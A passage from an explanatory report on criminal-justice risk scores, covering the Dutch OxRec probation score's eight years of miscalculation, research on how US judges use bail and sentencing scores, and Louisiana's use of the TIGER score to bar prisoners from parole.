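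The retreat matters less for a formula that uses race openly, since treating people differently by race can itself be intentional discrimination. In February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia refused to dismiss a Black veteran's Title VI suit against the United Network for Organ Sharing, the body that ran the transplant network. According to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*, he claims that the organisation artificially inflated his kidney function scores and so delayed his transplant. The judge has not decided whether the claim is correct.

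Remedies that use race openly may become easier to challenge for the same reason. LeadingAge's list of the provisions HHS deleted includes one that required organisations to make up for their own past discrimination and another that let them give special consideration to race when a programme was not adequately serving a group. OPTN's correction of waiting times is open only to Black candidates, because the multiplier had applied only to them.

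## The Dutch probation score that was miscalculated for eight years

When the three Dutch probation organisations adopted a reoffending score called OxRec in 2018, they removed an input linked to ethnicity but left the other weights unchanged. Kidney specialists, by contrast, refitted their whole equation when they took race out of it. The probation organisations also made worse mistakes in the software, and the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate found in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026) that they had never calculated the score correctly.

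### A published formula in advice to courts

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, had a stronger scientific basis than most risk scores. Researchers at Oxford fitted it to the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, published every weight in 2016 and gave it to the Dutch free of charge. In *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment*, its developers Fazel, Sariaslan and Fanshawe (2022) call it the most transparently reported tool of its kind that they know of.

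The Dutch version has 13 inputs, including age, sex, earlier violence, drug misuse, work, income and a score for the person's neighbourhood. It uses these to calculate the probability of reoffending within one year and within two years. For reoffending of any kind, a probability below 30 per cent counts as low risk and one above 50 per cent as high risk. For violent reoffending, the thresholds are 10 and 30 per cent.

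Probation officers used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. They advise prosecutors and judges on questions such as whether a suspect needs treatment or a prisoner could leave early. Their written advice includes the OxRec percentage and category. The Inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that mentioned the score.

### Swapped formulas and missing inputs

The Inspectorate compared the probation services' program code with the published formula and found three faults, all present since 2018. The software swapped two formulas, applying the one for prisoners to people outside prison and the one for people outside prison to prisoners. This understated prisoners' risk and overstated the risk of suspects and of convicted people outside prison. The software also classed anyone detained for less than six months as a non-prisoner. For these people the two faults cancelled out,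 because the swap gave them the prisoners' formula, so repairing only the swap would have made their scores wrong.

The third fault was an incorrect weight for drug misuse, which was 0.512 instead of 0.571 in the score for any reoffending. In a model of this type, that would lower a drug user's estimated risk from 50 per cent to about 48.

The formula also lacked two of its original inputs, migration background and severe mental illness. The probation services left out migration background because using it would have distinguished directly by ethnicity, which the Dutch constitution forbids. But they kept its weight in the formula and gave everyone 30.75 per cent of it, because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners who had a migration background. The Dutch test data did not record severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the formula assumed that nobody had it. An officer who knew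 that a client had psychosis could not enter this, so the client's score came out too low.

The remaining weights were based on data about Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but Dutch probation officers applied them to people who might not have been convicted. Eleven of the 13 inputs were also defined differently in the two countries. In the Swedish data, having a job meant paid work, but Dutch officers also counted volunteering and caring for children.

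The probation services had asked for a Dutch test before adopting OxRec. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019) followed 9,072 released prisoners and 6,329 people on probation for two years. OxRec considerably overestimated reoffending, so the developers lowered everyone's predictions in the same way without refitting the weights. On the random-pair measure of accuracy, also used for COMPAS and PATTERN, the score was right about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent in Sweden. The developers later argued that 68 per cent was probably a minimum, because the test had used stand-ins for some inputs that officers would record more accurately. That was a reasonable expectation, but the probation services never repeated the test.

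### A quarter, 21 per cent or 6 per cent?

To estimate the damage, the Inspectorate ran the formula on all 2.9 million or so possible combinations of inputs, once as the developers intended and once as the probation services had installed it:

| Risk category from the installed version | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

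Most of the errors understated risk. The estimated risk of any reoffending was too low in 75 per cent of the combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and too high in the rest, by an average of 6.2. Drug users and people with psychosis were especially likely to get scores that were too low, so the errors did not consistently make scores harsher for disadvantaged people. A score that is too low may spare someone restrictions, but it may also leave them without treatment and other people without protection. Scores for violent reoffending were less affected because the two formulas that the software had swapped differ less for violence.

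News coverage used a different figure. The Inspectorate said in its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), that "approximately a quarter" of recommendations had a wrong risk estimate. When a member of parliament asked about that figure, the junior justice minister, Van Bruggen, gave 21 per cent for any reoffending and 6 per cent for violent reoffending (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*).

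The figures are compatible. The share of combinations with at least one wrong category must be between 21 and 27 per cent, and would be about 26 per cent if the two kinds of error were unrelated. The Inspectorate does not explain the figure of "a quarter", which may refer to that share or be a loose rounding of 21 per cent.

These figures count simulated combinations of answers, not real people or recommendations, and a combination that describes thousands of clients has the same weight as one that describes nobody. Three of the form's four options for time in detention are six months or longer. If the simulation weighted the options equally, three-quarters of it concerned longer-term prisoners, whose scores the swap lowered. Suspects and people outside prison, whose scores the swap raised, probably make up more than a quarter of the real caseload, so overstated risk may have been more common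 in practice than the table suggests. The intended version also seems to have included migration background, in which case some of the "errors" came from removing an input that the services could not lawfully use.

Van Bruggen's predecessor, Rutte, told parliament that nobody could now establish whether officers would have given different advice, because their judgment cannot be reconstructed (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*). That is true, but the probation services have collected the inputs to the scores since 2018, so they could recalculate the scores with the corrected software and count how many people move to another category.

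### Why the errors lasted

O'Neil worried about numbers that nobody can challenge because the formula is secret. OxRec's formula was public, but the errors still lasted for more than seven years. Officers had little chance of noticing them because a risk of 36 per cent looks as plausible as one of 41, officers seldom learn whether a client reoffends, and the software did not show them which answers had raised the score.

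Publishing the formula eventually helped, because the Inspectorate could detect the wrong drug weight only by comparing it with the published one. Rudin and colleagues' case for open formulas therefore still holds, but someone also has to check that the installed program matches the formula. Testing both with a few invented cases would have exposed the swap before the program scored its first real client. The services had too few software tests to catch it, no schedule for testing the score's accuracy and no single person or body in charge of the score.

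The probation services encouraged their staff to trust OxRec. In a training podcast, officers heard that their own judgment was about as reliable as tossing a coin. They also heard that if OxRec rated someone low risk and they thought medium, they could check whether the percentage was only a point or two below the threshold and adjust their professional judgment accordingly.

The coin comparison has some basis in research. Lin and colleagues' participants did hardly better than chance on detailed LSI-R cases, but they were not probation officers. OxRec's own 68 per cent, on a measure where a coin would get 50, came from the published formula, not the faulty software. The podcast therefore gave no good reason to dismiss the officers' accuracy, and the services were miscalculating the score it compared them with.

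Other training material described OxRec as an aid that could not replace an officer's judgment. Of the five officers the Inspectorate interviewed, some said the score counted as much as their own assessment, saved them some thinking and could settle doubtful cases. Others said they still had to justify their rating in full and could depart from the score. The software displayed the OxRec result immediately before asking for the officer's final rating, which may have led officers to rate closer to the score.

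Officers' ratings matched OxRec's in 78 per cent of cases. If officers were adjusting their ratings to fit the score, this agreement was no evidence of accuracy, though managers could easily have taken it as a sign that the score worked.

"High" risk also means different things on different tools. Besides OxRec, the probation services use three scores for men suspected or convicted of sex offences. On one of these, the STATIC-99R, "high" starts at a 19.6 per cent chance of reoffending, while on OxRec it starts at 30 per cent for violence and 50 per cent for any offence. Officers see no percentages for the sex-offence scores, so they could easily assume that "high" always means the same thing. The Inspectorate found no coding errors in the three sex-offence tools, but two of them had apparently never been tested on Dutch offenders.

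### Neighbourhood and income

Repairing all the software faults would not remove the concern about discrimination. In 2020 the legal scholar Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The minister at the time replied that the input selected people by socio-economic status, not by ethnicity. That does not answer the objection, because an input that measures poverty can still act as a proxy for ethnicity.

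The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers neighbourhood and income likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its test, an organisation may use such proxies in a risk profile only if it shows that they substantially improve the predictions and that no reasonable alternative exists. Their use must also be proportionate, the benefits must outweigh the harm to individuals and society, and the organisation must keep monitoring quality. Otherwise, the institute considers the profile unlawful under the constitution and international treaties.

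The Inspectorate concluded that the probation services had not met these conditions. They had never compared OxRec with a version that lacked the two inputs. They had earlier defended the use of neighbourhood by saying that it had "minimal impact", changing the probabilities by 0 to 2 per cent on average, but an input that changes so little is unlikely to improve the predictions substantially.

Fazel and colleagues defend the neighbourhood input in more detail. Each step up a ten-step scale of deprivation multiplies the rate of reoffending by only 1.03, compared with 1.5 for a drug use disorder. Over the nine steps from the least to the most deprived areas, however, the multiplier grows to 1.03^9, or about 1.3. If this applies to violent reoffending, it would raise a 25 per cent risk to 31 per cent, enough to move someone from medium to high risk.

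Their best argument is that the neighbourhood effect in Sweden stayed the same when they adjusted for immigrant status. This is good evidence that the weight is not simply a proxy for immigrant status. But the legal test also concerns the effect on people. If people with a migration background more often live in deprived areas, the input will raise their scores more often, whatever the reason for its weight.

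The developers also point out that OxRec did not systematically overestimate risk in the Dutch test. They argue that a serious error for ethnic minorities would have shown in the overall results because these groups were large. But the overall results could easily have hidden such an error. Suppose OxRec gives 1,000 people a 30 per cent risk, and 300 of them belong to a minority. If 69 of the 300 reoffend (23 per cent) and 231 of the other 700 do (33 per cent), the total is 300, as predicted, and the score looks perfectly calibrated. Fazel and colleagues accept that testing calibration by ethnic group would settle the question, but do not report doing so. They do not separately defend the use of income.

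Van Bruggen agreed in March 2026 that neighbourhood, income and education are statistically associated with reoffending, and that ignoring such factors could make the estimates less realistic. The probation services will remove an input only if it makes an unjustified distinction (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*). This is a fair reading of the law, but besides proving an association with reoffending, the services need to show how much accuracy they would lose by refitting OxRec without the two inputs.

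### The suspension

The Inspectorate warned the probation services in July 2025. The services corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. Van Bruggen said that stopping earlier would have been irresponsible because so many officers first needed new working arrangements. Officers now assess risk with a structured questionnaire, and measures such as a second reader or discussion with colleagues replace the score.

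The services intend to bring OxRec back after checking all the software and investigating the two disputed inputs. The government promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026. Van Bruggen said nobody had demonstrably received a harsher punishment because of the scores. That is little reassurance, because the government also says nobody can trace their effects.

### Does the EU AI Act apply?

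The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, bans systems that use profiling alone to predict whether a person will offend. The Inspectorate thinks the ban does not cover OxRec because an officer makes the final assessment and considers other information. It therefore classes OxRec as a high-risk system, which is legal but subject to strict duties on data quality, documentation, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Because OxRec was already in use, the Inspectorate expects most of these duties to apply from 2 August 2030. The duty to train staff to use AI responsibly already applies.

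The probation services had argued that OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning while in use, but the Act does not require that. It is harder to say whether a regression method from the 1970s counts as AI, and Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, see arguments on both sides. OxRec derived its weights from past cases, as machine-learning systems do, but people chose its inputs and decided how they would combine. Yet the same is true of a simple method common in spam filters, which computer scientists readily call machine learning. A broad definition could also cover much of the ordinary statistics behind credit checks and heart-disease scores.

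Oddly, the Inspectorate reads the Act as excluding the three sex-offence scores because people devised their scoring rules by hand, even though officers use them for the same kind of advice. By that logic, the Act would also exclude Burgess's 1928 tally, which gave one point per factor.

The Act's duties cover many of the faults in this case, but a legal duty does not guarantee compliance. EU privacy law already required the probation services to assess the risks of profiling people with OxRec, but they commissioned that assessment only after the Inspectorate found it missing.

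## What judges do with scores: Kentucky, Virginia and controlled experiments

Nobody can now establish what Dutch probation officers would have advised without OxRec. In the United States, researchers have compared what judges decide with a score, what they decide without one, and what would happen if courts always followed the score. The strongest case for scores comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a simulation of New York City bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg, who also worked on the theorem about conflicting tests of fairness, and four colleagues. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce misconduct before trial by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing misconduct. Kentucky, Virginia and a Wisconsin county have given scores to real judges, with much smaller benefits.

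### The New York simulation

The researchers used records of more than half a million defendants. The misconduct they counted was mainly failure to appear in court, which depends much less on policing than arrest does. New York also suited the comparison because judges there are supposed to base bail only on the risk of misconduct before trial. A sentencing judge also considers what the offender deserves, so a harsh sentence doesn't necessarily mean the judge predicted a new crime.

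The main obstacle was that the records could not show what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers got around much of this problem because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 15 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 miss court. The researchers can then use the algorithm's scores to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and count them as jailed. If six of those ten missed court, nine of the remaining 80 did, three fewer than among the 80 the strict judge released. The researchers know all these outcomes because the lenient judge actually released all 90 defendants.

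That method does not work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For them, the researchers had to rely on released defendants with similar records, and they repeated the simulation under different assumptions about how much the judges saw that was not in the records.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on scores and judges, describes a pattern in the judges' mistakes. Judges released defendants with a 75 per cent risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from all levels of risk, rather than just the next riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing risky people accused of something minor and jailing safer people accused of something serious. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions reduced misconduct more than the judges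 did, probably because it copied their usual habits without the variation from one hearing to the next.

The simulated gains did not require jailing a larger share of Black or Hispanic defendants. The algorithm could reduce racial disparities and keep most of its advantage over the judges, so the judges' lower accuracy was not necessary for greater racial equality.

Ashesh Rambachan, an economist, reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. Courthouse News quotes his estimate that "at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes". This is a minimum, so some of the other 80 per cent may make them too. Using an algorithm only where judges made such mistakes improved on their decisions. Whether replacing all their decisions was an improvement depended on how much jailing a court would accept to prevent misconduct.

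The simulation is a limited guide for other courts. Its algorithm combined many decision trees fitted to New York's records, whereas most courts that use a score have a simple points formula. The simulation also assumed that courts would follow every recommendation, but real judges can ignore them.

### Kentucky's 2011 bail law

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, but until 2011 judges could choose whether to look at the result. A law that took effect in June 2011 required them to consider it. The state also began recommending release without money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, though judges did not have to follow the recommendation.

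In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar and economist Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases from before and after the change. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, with a larger increase among low- and moderate-risk defendants. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

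The effect on who left jail was even smaller. If judges had followed every recommendation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), but it rose by 4. Part of the difference between the 13 points and the 4 is probably that many people who no longer had to pay bail would have managed to pay it and gone home anyway. They still saved money, which matters to a poor family. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased slightly, so Kentucky did not match the New York simulation, in which more people were released without an increase in misconduct.

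Kentucky's law required judges to look at a risk prediction and also recommended what to do about it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction, using bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. The formula did not change during those years, and only low- and moderate-risk cases got the new recommendation, so high-risk cases could serve as the comparison group. Decisions not to set money bail increased by 50 per cent in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk cases.

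Some of that increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored the scores and now had to read them. To estimate how often judges had ignored the scores, Albright compared bail decisions on either side of the line between low and moderate risk. The recommendation was the same on both sides, so any difference had to come from the risk label. She concluded that judges had already used the label in about 80 per cent of cases before the law. After allowing for the other cases, she estimated that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent among cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

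A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no earlier convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. Judges could tell without a formula that these defendants were low risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

She argues that following the state's recommendation protects judges, because they can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a serious crime. This explanation fits her results better than the idea that judges learned something new about risk, though nobody observed the judges' motives directly. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025), a sociological study of pretrial hearings, also describes judges who use scores selectively to handle the competing pressures of their job.

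Albright's data end in 2013, before most of the decline that Stevenson found. The recommendations may therefore have protected judges from blame most strongly while the law was new. According to Criminal Legal News, the decline may also have happened because later legal changes gave judges more room to ignore the recommendations and nobody supervised how judges used them.

### Virginia's judges and young offenders

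In Virginia the score affected sentences. From 2003, judges sentencing people for certain non-violent felonies received a score for each person and a recommendation to punish those with low scores without jail or prison. The legislature hoped to imprison fewer low-risk people without endangering the public.

Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac compared sentencing before and after the score's introduction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), they found that judges responded to the score, but that the changes brought no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In the paper's 2019 version, they reported that sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores, and that the score's influence weakened over time.

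Age explains part of the disappointing result. Young people get high scores because they reoffend more often, but Virginia's judges tended to sentence them more leniently than the score implied. Those judges may still have judged the risk correctly. Courts have long been more lenient with young people because they are less responsible for what they do, so a judge who wants to punish according to blame will disagree with a score that depends heavily on age. The leniency may not have reduced public safety much either, if Ilyana Kuziemko's finding that longer terms deter young offenders least also holds in Virginia.

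Other departures from the advice are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that race also predicted departures, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences even after the researchers accounted for other characteristics. That could reflect bias, or facts about the cases that the data did not include.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice to keep low scorers out of prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have risen slightly. This is roughly the trade-off the legislature had wanted. But the estimate assumes that the people judges imprisoned would have behaved like released people with the same score. If judges had noticed warning signs that the score missed, the increase in reoffending would have been larger.

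### How equal scores can lead to unequal treatment

A score changes what happens to a defendant only if somebody acts on it. Two defendants with the same score can therefore be treated differently, and validation studies that only compare scores with later arrests will not show this.

In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that Kentucky judges rejected the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. The difference was most apparent at moderate risk. Stevenson, quoted in Criminal Legal News, said judges interpreted "moderate" as low risk for white defendants but as "a signal of higher risk" for Black defendants. The label may encourage this because it leaves judges to decide whether to treat the risk as low or high.

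A gap can also arise without any judge treating Black and white defendants differently. Suppose that everyone in two counties has a moderate score and a recommendation for release without bail, but one county's judge follows the advice twice as often as the other's:

| | Share of advice followed | White defendants released without bail | Black defendants released without bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First county | 80% | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 |
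| Second county | 40% | 16 of 40 | 24 of 60 |
| Both counties | 60% | 88 of 130 (68%) | 32 of 70 (46%) |

Each judge is even-handed, but most of the white defendants live where the judge follows the advice. Albright (2024) reports that Kentucky's decision-makers did vary in how closely they followed the recommendations. When Stevenson allowed for different trends in different parts of the state, she found the law had no effect on the racial gap in detention. The two results are compatible because Albright studied whether judges set money bail, and some defendants can pay it and be released.

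The two causes need different remedies. Training a judge to treat moderate-risk defendants alike would not help in the invented counties, because the problem there is that one judge rarely uses the recommendation.

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) found a similar effect for social class in an experiment with 340 American judges, reported in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*. Each judge sentenced a fictional defendant, either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and saw the case with or without a risk assessment. Including the assessment lowered the chance of incarceration for affluent defendants and raised it for poor ones.

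The judges saw the same kind of risk information about both, so the difference came from how they used it. This may be because a risk assessment leads judges to count a deprived background as a sign of danger, as the LSI-R does, rather than as a reason for leniency. The controlled experiment is good evidence about cause, but the judges read a short invented case and knew that nobody would go to prison.

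In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, members of the public who saw an algorithm's estimates predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants. Among defendants rated high risk, however, it tended to raise participants' estimates more when the defendant was Black. In another 2019 experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

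### The randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, assigned scores at random from mid-2017 until the end of 2019, which none of the Kentucky or Virginia studies could do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this as the first randomised field trial of risk scores in judicial decisions. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points formula with nine inputs, mostly about criminal history and past court attendance. The PSA rates the risk of a new offence and the risk of missing court, each from 1 to 6, and flags some people as more likely to commit violence. A second set of rules, the Decision Making Framework, turns the ratings into a recommendation about bail and supervision.

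After an arrest, a court official called a commissioner held a short hearing and chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment in advance. The commissioner and both lawyers received the PSA report in a random half of cases, and nobody received it in the other half.

Associated Press (2019) described one hearing in which the report may have determined the outcome. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, one involving an alleged attack on his fiancée, and had missed a court date. Commissioner Brian Asmus called it "a close call", then ordered a signature bond and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

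Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that such influence was real but modest. These were the decisions for people rated 5 for the risk of a new offence:

| | Signature bond | Bail of $500 or less | Higher bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the PSA report | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Without it | 58% | 19% | 23% |

Yet the share of cases in which people committed new offences before the case ended was almost the same, at 28 per cent with the report and 27 per cent without it. There was also no significant change in violence, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

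This result still allows for a small benefit. If the 1,891 cases used in later analyses were split evenly, a rough calculation puts the true effect on new offences between a fall of about 3 percentage points and a rise of about 5. A benefit as large as the one simulated in New York, which would have lowered a 27 per cent rate to about 20 per cent, is very unlikely.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the PSA did a poor job of distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk defendants in Dane County, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. The second is that bail made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that the commissioner's decision would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of people, who would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not under a stricter decision such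 as low cash bail.

The second explanation alone would be enough to produce a null result. Among 100 people with a rating of 5, the report moved about 13 from a signature bond to bail. If bail changed the behaviour of 5 per cent of those 13, the report would affect fewer than one person in 100, so even a perfect score could achieve little in such a court.

In the latest analysis, published in 2025, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues compared commissioners with the PSA itself. Commissioners who saw the report followed its recommendation about 70 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the report's influence, because commissioners who didn't see it must often have made the same decision. Commissioners' rates of false positives and false negatives were no different with the report than without it, for men or women and for white or non-white defendants.

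In Dane County, following the PSA's recommendations in every case would have led to more mistakes than commissioners made deciding alone. In particular, it would have produced more false positives, imposing cash bail on more people who would not have offended anyway. In New York, by contrast, a model outperformed judges. The difference between the tools probably explains much of this, since the New York model was complex and fitted to local records, while the PSA is a short national formula. Neither study supports a general claim that scores are better or worse than judges.

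### Which judges should override a score?

Advocates of human oversight hope that a judge will follow a score when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Victoria Angelova and colleagues tested this with 62 bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. On this measure, a judge would do as well as the algorithm if they overrode it only because they preferred leniency, but worse if they overrode it because they predicted misconduct poorly.

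About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The others beat it, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. They were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address is a weak predictor of misconduct. With only 62 judges, the successful group was very small, so these habits are only tentative evidence of what good judges do.

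Human review can correct a score, but a court cannot assume that it will. Similarly, doctors corrected only a small part of the bias in the care-management score. A court that wants useful overrides would have to record them, check how the released defendants behaved, and tell judges the results. Breaking the records down by race and by judge would also reveal disparities like those found in Kentucky.

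Older studies look more encouraging. A 2019 review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies and found that after risk tools were introduced, the odds of incarceration were 0.63 times what they would otherwise have been. If half of a group of defendants would have been jailed without a tool, about 39 per cent would be jailed with one. The odds of reoffending also fell, to 0.85 times their previous level. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and places that adopt a score often adopt other reforms alongside it. The Dane County result, which comes from a much stronger design, is a reason to doubt that the scores caused most of those reductions.

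### Improve the scores or abandon them?

In February 2020, the Pretrial Justice Institute, a US organisation that had promoted pretrial scores for years, withdrew its support. It concluded that the scores could no longer be part of a fair pretrial system, mainly because they derive from data that reflect racial inequality. The reversal mattered because the institute, like many of the scores' supporters, had wanted to replace money bail with decisions based on risk.

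Ben Green went further in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (2020), arguing that scores look like a neutral technical reform but leave in place the harmful practice of jailing people for what they might do. He also argues that judges' discretion prevents even the promised reductions in jailing. Worse, in his view, an official formula can make detention look scientific and draw attention away from larger reforms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he adds that people are generally bad at detecting an algorithm's errors, so requiring a human to make the final decision may do little except give a faulty tool more legitimacy.

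The evidence supports Green on discretion. Kentucky's gains faded, Virginia had no detectable gains, and most of the judges in Angelova's study reduced accuracy when they overrode the recommendations. It is less clear that scores delay other reforms. New Jersey began using the PSA in 2017 as part of the same reform that almost ended money bail. The Dane County trial found no harm from the PSA, but it could not have detected whether using the PSA made other reforms less likely.

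Researchers who would keep scores can reply that judges still make predictions without them, and that New York's judges predicted badly. Kleinberg's simulation suggests that a good local model could keep many people out of jail, which would help them far more that night than a more principled debate about detention could. This is a serious argument for building better tools and watching how judges use them, but a much weaker one for using the PSA in a county where commissioners predict better without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had at most modest effects so far, and see little sign that judges follow them blindly.

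Another option is to use predictions in as few cases as possible. Yale Scientific explained that under a New York law that took effect in January 2020, most people arrested for non-violent offences went free without bail, whatever their risk. One forecast was that the number of people in pretrial detention would fall by 43 per cent. Julia Dressel, whose experiment with Hany Farid compared COMPAS with untrained people, welcomed the change because she thinks risk should not decide whether an untried person is free. Louisiana also took away discretion, but it did so by giving the score more weight, letting it bar prisoners from a parole hearing.

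Albright's findings give some support to New York's approach. In Kentucky, judges made more lenient decisions even for defendants whose low risk was obvious, so much of the benefit came from the state's recommendation and probably didn't require a formula. A legislature can tell judges to release people charged with minor offences unless there is a specific reason not to. For serious charges, where a wrong release can lead to a death and a wrong detention can make someone lose a job or home, judges will still have to estimate risk. A score can help most in those cases, but only if it predicts better than the judges in that court and they know when to follow it.

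## Louisiana's TIGER score and the end of parole hearings

Since August 2024, Louisiana law has allowed the parole board to release only prisoners rated low risk by a score called TIGER. Officials cancel the hearings of people rated moderate or high risk, and the board cannot ignore a score it disagrees with, as judges in Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County could. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica, which investigated the law with the news site Verite News, that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large numbers of prisoners from parole.

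### A tool for deciding who needs help

TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions Gaining Enhanced Reentry. Ed Shihadeh, a sociologist at Louisiana State University (LSU), and the lawyer Keith Nordyke developed it with the state corrections department, using a $1.75 million federal grant. According to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), they used 15 years of records on what happened to more than 100,000 people after leaving the state's prisons.

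Nordyke told ProPublica that prisons were supposed to flood the people at highest risk with addiction counselling, therapy and job training. A 2017 grant from the Bureau of Justice Assistance followed the same plan and was meant to pay for services for 1,000 people at moderate or high risk, so a moderate rating could get a prisoner extra help at that time.

LSU reports that TIGER is at least 80 per cent accurate, compared with 62 per cent for the 13-question form it replaced, but does not define accuracy. If accuracy means the share of correct predictions, the old form was only slightly better than predicting that nobody would return to prison, since 42 to 47 per cent of people returned within five years. If it means the random-pair measure, TIGER is about as good as PATTERN, the federal prison score. The 2017 grant was to include an independent test of TIGER's predictions, but no result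 appears to have been published.

One of TIGER's creators told ProPublica, fairly, that it was never meant to keep people in prison, but parole was part of the plan from early on. The Louisiana Department of Public Safety & Corrections' *Reentry Initiatives & Transitional Work Programs* says the original grant was for a tool to inform decisions by "all criminal justice stake holders". A 1990 Louisiana statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Louisiana § 15:574.21*, had already directed the parole board to use a risk score.

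The board began using TIGER in 2018, and a low score could help a prisoner get out. Andrew Hundley, sentenced to life at 15, had his score calculated specially for his parole hearing. It was low, and he left prison in 2016. LSU law students later cited low scores when they argued for their clients' release.

### How the 2024 law changed the score's role

The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), written by State Senator Patrick McMath, requires both a low-risk TIGER rating and a unanimous panel vote for parole. Panels usually have three members. Under the wording it replaced, two votes were enough if the prisoner had a low-risk rating and met several other conditions, and a prisoner without that rating needed all three.

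Strictly speaking, the rating is a condition for granting parole, not for holding a hearing. But the corrections department checks it and the prisoner's disciplinary record before deciding who is eligible, according to the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

The score can only count against release. The board may still refuse someone rated low risk, but it cannot free someone rated moderate, however strong the case. Under PATTERN, federal prisoners with a high rating can at least petition the warden to use their credits. The Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles also uses a risk score in parole decisions, but under its rules the score does not require a decision either way.

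The Louisiana law requires "a validated risk assessment instrument" approved by the head of the corrections department but does not name TIGER, so that official could presumably adopt a different tool without a new vote in the legislature.

All this applies only to people imprisoned for crimes committed before August 2024. For later crimes, a companion law abolished parole for nearly everyone, making Louisiana the first state to do so in almost 25 years (Sanders, 2024, *An Act of Regression*).

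### Two men with the same rating

According to ProPublica, TIGER's inputs include a prisoner's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. Most of these facts are fixed before the prisoner arrives, and none of the inputs measures efforts to reform in prison. In PATTERN, by contrast, completing courses lowers a prisoner's risk score.

Suppose 100 prisoners have identical pasts, but only 50 have completed drug treatment. After release, 12 of those 50 would return to prison, compared with 28 of the other 50. A score based only on the past would give all 100 the average risk of 40 per cent, although the true rates are 24 per cent for those who completed treatment and 56 per cent for those who did not. The 2024 law requires prisoners to complete any drug treatment they need, but only as an additional condition, so treatment cannot make up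 for a moderate rating.

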